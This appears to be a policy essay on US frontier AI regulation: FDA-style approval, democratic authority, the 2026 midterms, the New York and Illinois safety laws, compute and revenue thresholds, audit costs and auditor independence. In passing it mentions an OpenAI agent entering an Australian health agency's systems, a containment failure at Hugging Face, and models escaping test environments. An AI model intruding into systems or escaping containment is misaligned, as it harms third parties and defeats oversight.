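Such a rule is a step toward approval regulation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell write that approval regulation combines a minimum amount of experimentation with a government license that depends on it. Officials therefore need to know what product they are approving, which experiments count and what result is good enough.

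The FDA can usually answer these questions. A pill's chemical composition does not change after approval, and trials can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Carpenter and Ezell think AI models fit less well because the product is hard to define, several companies may share responsibility for it, and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. A developer can update a model after release, and a customer can connect it to new tools. In the example, nobody has agreed how many extra successes among 20 people should block a release. However, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, and they expect better tests and experience with other rules to solve some of these problems.

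The default when officials haven't decided also matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, much as the American AI Security Act would allow a release after a missed deadline. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety data for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

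The thalidomide case shows that a deadline can work if reviewers may suspend it when the evidence is inadequate. Without that power, a developer could submit weak tests and wait for the deadline to pass. But if a model can never be released without a decision, a slow or understaffed agency can keep a useful one off the market without penalty. Congress dealt with that problem for drugs in 1992 by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers, who in return had to meet target dates.

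### Who may decide when people disagree

Each of these bills would let some people impose their view of AI risk on others who reject it. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that this is normal in politics, because people need a common policy but disagree, even in good faith, about what it should be. A majority vote gives each person's view equal weight, so those who lose have a reason to respect the result even if they think it is wrong.

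Thomas Christiano makes a related argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People tend to misunderstand one another's interests and favor their own, so everyone needs to be able to see that society treats them as an equal, and equal votes let them see it. A person who defies the result of a vote acts as if their judgment deserved more weight than everyone else's.

On this view, Congress does not have to prove that AI is dangerous before regulating it. Without a law, the developer decides whether to release the model whose danger is unclear. Its executives may know more about the model than voters do, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk other people should bear.

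The argument is a reason to prefer a public statute to the private letter that suspended Fable 5, because legislators can debate a statute and voters can replace the legislators. It is not a reason to prefer strict rules to lenient ones, since if Congress debates these bills and rejects them all, that decision has the same authority as passing one.

Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority if it takes away other people's votes or basic liberties, and that its authority weakens when the same minority loses almost every time. A few rich companies with well-paid lobbyists are hardly a powerless minority, but they keep their right to free speech, and the US Constitution forbids Congress from passing a law that punishes a particular company without a trial. Congress also does not represent future generations or people outside the United States, such as the Australians whose health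 agency an OpenAI agent entered.

A majority also owes the losing side reasons. Waldron defends legislatures because their members argue before they vote, which respondents to an opinion poll need not do. The FRONTIER Act would hold the Secretary to a stricter standard by requiring written reasons for a final order that a court can examine. US courts rarely demand that much of Congress, but opponents would have a better reason to accept a statute if Congress explained in it which harms it addresses and why its duties should reduce them.

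Most legislators can't judge the results of a pathogen test themselves, so they have to rely on experts. Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims and leave much of the choice of means to experts. A statistician can judge whether seven successes against four could be chance. But the FRONTIER Act largely leaves private evaluators to decide how much risk of mass death to accept in return for new medicines, which is a question about aims.

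Congress could instead set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of harm, or tell the department to set one after public debate. Aviation regulators similarly require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Evaluators' estimates for AI would be far less reliable than those for aircraft, but evaluators would no longer choose how much danger the public must accept.

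### The November election and the bills' prospects

In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails.

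The poll is good evidence that many people are worried, but it combined AI with data centers. Many communities also voted on data centers directly, and Landes attributes the results mainly to concern about electricity bills, noise and local infrastructure. The poll does not show which bill voters would choose. It also does not show how dangerous the models are, because most voters have no more evidence about that than the experts who disagree. On the democratic argument, public concern gives Congress good reason to take up the subject, but Congress still has to examine the evidence.

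President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need every Democrat and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Sanders hopes Trump can still be persuaded because he "changes his mind every day."

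None of the five proposals had become law by early December. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The Sanders-Casar bill was also in committee in both chambers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since the day it was introduced. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

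## Who is covered and who pays

While Congress debates its bills, the states decide which American developers have safety duties and who pays for them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028. Both laws closely follow California's SB 53 but also make the largest developers pay for their own supervision.

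### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. As in California, the heavier duties, such as following a published safety framework, apply only to "large" developers. These are developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois also require them to pay fees and file a statement naming their main owners. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

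According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that replaced this test with California's.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A startup that downloads an open model and adapts it is a harder case, because the New York and Illinois laws both count the original training run as well as the fine-tuning toward the computing power threshold. In New York, coverage depends on how much computing power the startup itself used.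 The Illinois law is less explicit, but it also defines a developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power" above the threshold, so a court would probably exclude a startup that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning.

Each large developer must pay a "pro rata" share of what the state spends on administering the law. Neither law specifies whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. Suppose administration costs $3 million a year and six companies are covered, one with revenue of $500 million and five with $50 billion each. If the shares are equal, each company pays $500,000, which is 0.1 percent of the smallest company's revenue and 0.001 percent of each larger company's. If the shares are proportional to revenue, the smallest company pays about $6,000.

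Illinois also makes each large developer hire and pay its own auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a framework as required, and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. When Illinois passed the law, neither California nor New York required audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has since begun to set up its own audit system.

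The penalty for skipping an audit may be too low. If an audit costs $5 million, a company that refuses to hire an auditor would save more than the maximum fine, even for a repeat violation. It would still risk bad publicity and possibly fines for other violations. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

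### Where the thresholds fall

The table compares the main tests for coverage. A developer must meet every test in its row.

| Law or bill | Training compute (operations) | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | None | More than $100 million to train the model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, all developers | More than 10^26 | None | None |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, large developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in the previous year | None |
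| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, all developers | More than 10^26 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million over three years | At least $1 billion on AI development over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion over three years | At least $10 billion on AI development over three years |

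The EU's AI Act has no financial test, so a startup above its threshold has the same basic duties as Google. Under the Act's preamble, though, small companies should have simpler ways to comply.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would classify some companies differently. A company that earned $20 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. The reverse would be true of a company that earned $600 million a year but spent only $200 million on development over three years.

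A company with a lot of money and no sales can avoid the heavier duties under both. Safe Superintelligence, a startup cofounded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a frontier model, it would have only the basic duties, because the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties depend on revenue as well as spending. That seems a mistake, because a model can be stolen or escape its test environment before it brings in any revenue.

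### What compliance costs

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million audit (an invented price) would take 10 percent of revenue at a company with $50 million, 1 percent at one with $500 million, and 0.01 percent at one with $50 billion. Financial audits show a similar pattern. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest public companies paid a median of 1.14 percent of revenue in audit fees, while the largest paid 0.13 percent.

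Illinois avoids the 10 percent case by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The drawback is that a developer with revenue of $499 million pays nothing for an audit, while one with $501 million pays the full price. Even so, a company that can afford to train a frontier model can bear a cost of 1 percent of revenue.

Published estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on which costs they include. The Commerce Department estimated that Biden's reporting rule would take each company about 330 hours a year, or roughly $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The department counted only the time spent on reporting, since the rule did not require new tests. An agency that wants to adopt a rule also has a reason to keep its cost estimate low.

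Two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act differed widely. Both were for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, not frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission, which had proposed the law, estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000, which included building a quality management system from scratch. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study replied that building one was a one-off cost that only companies without such a system would face.

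An estimate of what an audit law costs frontier developers has to state what each company would have done without it. OpenAI has already hired four outside evaluators, so an Illinois audit may add little to its costs. A developer that has never let outsiders examine its work would first have to organize its records, train staff and secure its premises.

### Four ways to share the burden

Debates about who should pay for shared problems such as climate change have produced several principles of fairness. Four are useful here, and the state laws combine them without explaining how.

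**Those who create the risk pay.** Governments endorsed this principle for pollution in the Rio Declaration, and it gives AI developers a financial reason to build safer models. But charging for a risk requires measuring it, and nobody can measure catastrophic AI risk reliably, so the laws use computing power as a rough substitute.

**Those who profit pay.** Applied strictly, this principle would also cover the cloud companies and chipmakers that earn money from frontier training, but none of the thresholds in the table does so. Revenue is also a poor measure of profit, since a developer can take in $500 million and lose several billion.

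The $500 million threshold follows the principle that those most able to pay should pay. The threshold is easy to apply, but a company's wealth is no guide to whether its model is dangerous.

**Taxpayers should cover part of the cost of safety work that benefits everyone.** Better tests and shared incident records help every developer and the public, but a company that pays for them can't charge everyone who learns from them. Taxpayers already share the cost when a government laboratory develops a new test. New York and Illinois instead charge large developers the full cost of administration.

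The principles often agree about a rich company with a dangerous product. They conflict in the four cases below.

| Developer | Creates the risk | Profits | Is able to pay | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company with a dangerous model | Pays a lot | Pays little | Pays little | Some case for subsidized testing |
| Rich company with a safe model | Pays little | Pays a lot | Pays a lot | Weak case for a subsidy |
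| University | Pays according to the danger | Pays little | Depends on its budget | Strong case for a subsidy |
| Developer of an open model | Pays for danger it can't undo later | May earn little from free copies | Depends on its size | Strong case if researchers use the model |

A law can resolve much of the conflict by deciding who must take a precaution separately from who pays for it. A small restaurant has to cook chicken as thoroughly as a large one, because undercooked chicken makes customers just as ill. Similarly, a small company whose model could help someone build a weapon should have to test and secure the model. Its size is a reason to help it pay for the test, perhaps from a fund that larger developers contribute to. The state laws instead excuse small companies from writing a framework at all.

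One objection to subsidies is that they reward companies for building dangerous models. That is a good reason not to subsidize security or containment, which are ordinary costs of handling something hazardous. The objection is weaker for tests, because other developers and the government can learn from the results.

The rich company with a safe model has a fair complaint under the first principle. Neither New York nor Illinois lets a large developer escape its duties by showing that its model is harmless, whereas the EU allows a developer to try. The counterargument is that someone has to test the model before anyone knows it is safe. This is weaker for a model far less capable than the leading ones, where only the developer's ability to pay would justify a full assessment.

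New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that shares computing power among universities. Without the exemption, Columbia University, which has more than $6 billion in annual revenue, would count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model. Illinois has no such exemption, but its definition of a covered "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization," which might exclude state universities.

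Few universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so New York's exemption for them has little effect on safety today. It is still poorly designed, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when academics train it, and they tend to publish their work. A better rule would waive the fees for universities but still require them to report incidents.

Neither state exempts developers who release their model weights openly. Both laws define deploying a model to include letting others modify or copy it, so an open release triggers the transparency report. The paperwork costs an open developer about as much as it costs other developers, but the duties that apply after release work less well. The developer can't see how people use their copies, so it may never learn of an incident, and it can't stop them from removing the safeguards.

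Making open developers pay for all the harm their models could enable might end open releases, which benefit researchers and small businesses that could not otherwise afford a strong model. Ignoring the danger would leave victims to bear the harm. The most reasonable compromise is to concentrate on testing before release, while the developer can still decide against releasing the model, and to use public money to test open models that many people will use.

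### Who should choose the auditor

Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still decides which auditor to hire the next year. An auditor that expects $5 million a year for five years has $25 million to lose by displeasing a client. There are only a handful of large developers, so the auditor could not easily replace that client.

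The law also does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm may audit a developer and sell it advice at the same time. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other work than for the audit.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, covers 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the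 measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The comparison has limits. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. And while an inspector can measure smoke again the next day, there is no agreed way to measure whether a company's AI safeguards are adequate. However, an Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company did what it promised, and a second auditor could repeat much of that check.

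Illinois could adopt part of this system without much difficulty. It already collects fees from large developers, so it could add the cost of audits to those fees, then choose and pay the auditors itself. Developers would object that an unsuitable auditor might leak secrets or misunderstand the work. The state could answer by letting each developer reject one or two candidates from a list of qualified firms.

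The FRONTIER Act would only partly secure evaluators' independence from the AI industry. The U.S. House text requires the department to make evaluators disclose their funding and to license only those that have shown such independence. The Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. But developers would still pay their own evaluators, and the bill's highest tier is likely to include only a few clients.

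### Rules that help the largest companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, and critics suspect it when large AI developers ask for safety laws.

Such effects can happen even if nobody plans them. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. They found that sites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent and that the market among the remaining vendors became 17 percent more concentrated. Smaller vendors lost market share to Google, apparently because website owners thought a large vendor was safer.

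The exemptions in the New York and Illinois laws are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the laws were written to burden small rivals. The audit, the framework, the fees and the main penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup below the compute threshold has no duties, and one above it can meet the transparency duty with a short document.

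The lobbying record is also mixed. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed SB 315 while an industry trade group opposed it. OpenAI may have supported the law because it could comply more cheaply than others. But its competitors in the large tier are mostly wealthy companies such as Google and Meta, and a yearly audit would hardly drive them out of the market.

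Companies can also capture a law by weakening it, and there is better evidence of that. In June 2025, New York's legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. The amended law cut both figures by 90% and adopted much of California's text. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the legislature's findings describe frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had already established. Requiring what the leading companies already do costs them little and gives their methods official approval. Legislators may have had honest motives, since they often start from existing practice, but the public gains less than the list of duties suggests.

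A company growing toward the threshold has the most legitimate complaint, because it must prepare for audits that its larger competitors have already learned to handle. Once it first qualifies, Illinois gives it 90 days to hire an auditor, a short time given how few firms have the right expertise. A longer first deadline would reduce this disadvantage without exempting anyone permanently.

### Regulating the model or the company

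Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes avoiding compute thresholds altogether and instead covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.

A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved partly because it used more computing power to answer each question, which such a threshold ignores. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. It is also unclear which operations to count, so two states could set the same threshold and cover different models. For example, if a training run fails halfway and restarts, the developer could count the lost work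 or leave it out.

A law could instead name dangerous abilities and cover any model that has them. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Spending is easier to check, because it appears in a company's accounts, and it changes more slowly than the technology.

They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works. A thief might steal its research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety tests. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument because it involved poor containment and more than one model, so a rule about any one model would only partly address it.

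A spending threshold misses a different risk. A company could spend $20 million on a specialized biology model that helps people design pathogens, and neither the $1 billion test nor a limit of 10^26 operations would cover it. Biden's reporting order had a lower threshold for such models, but the later US laws dropped it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim their approach should be the only one, and this risk is a good reason to keep a narrow rule about models as well.

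Cheaper training makes a fixed compute threshold obsolete in two ways. First, more companies can afford to cross it. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million now and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $17.5 million in six years. Many businesses could then become frontier developers, although the revenue test would still exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

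Second, developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, which is below every American threshold in the table. A few months later it would fall below the EU's as well. This is harmless if only the newest models are dangerous, because they will probably still use more than 10^26 operations. But if today's best models can already help an attacker, later models with the same ability would go unregulated because they need less computing.

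The FRONTIER Act would require the department to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk, but the department could only raise them. It could therefore exempt harmless models but could not add a cheap and dangerous one. Supporters may fear that an agency able to lower the thresholds would extend its own power, but Congress could address that by requiring evidence and public comment before any reduction.

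A more durable law would apply the main duties to any company above a spending threshold, whether or not it has revenue. It would also add a narrow test for specialized models with a demonstrated dangerous ability. The law could still use compute to determine who has to file a short notice.

### Costs that fall on other people

Estimates of what safety duties cost developers leave out the cost of having no rules. When he signed SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that without guardrails a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people," the Daily Herald reports. The 2026 intrusions are modest examples of costs falling on others. Hugging Face had to stop and investigate an attack that it did nothing to cause, and Services Australia took a public website offline.

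Those losses count in favor of a duty only if the duty would have prevented them. An Illinois audit might have found that OpenAI was ignoring its own containment rules, but because the audits are yearly, it could also have come months too late. Regulation has victims too, such as the customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. A fair comparison would include both groups, which most published estimates leave out.

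Conflicting state rules also add costs that a single company can't avoid. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork," according to the Office of Representative Obernolte. So far the state laws differ little. DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging national standard for transparency, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law generally follows the other two, apart from the audit. A developer can write one framework for all three states and use the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. It still has to file ownership statements every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay fees in both.

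The cost would grow if more states added their own audits or counted computing power differently. Illinois bars its cities from making their own rules for frontier models, and it will accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict, including on audits. New York may accept a federal standard for incident reports. If Congress does nothing, the cheapest way to reduce duplication would be for states to accept compliance with each other's laws, but neither Illinois nor New York does this.
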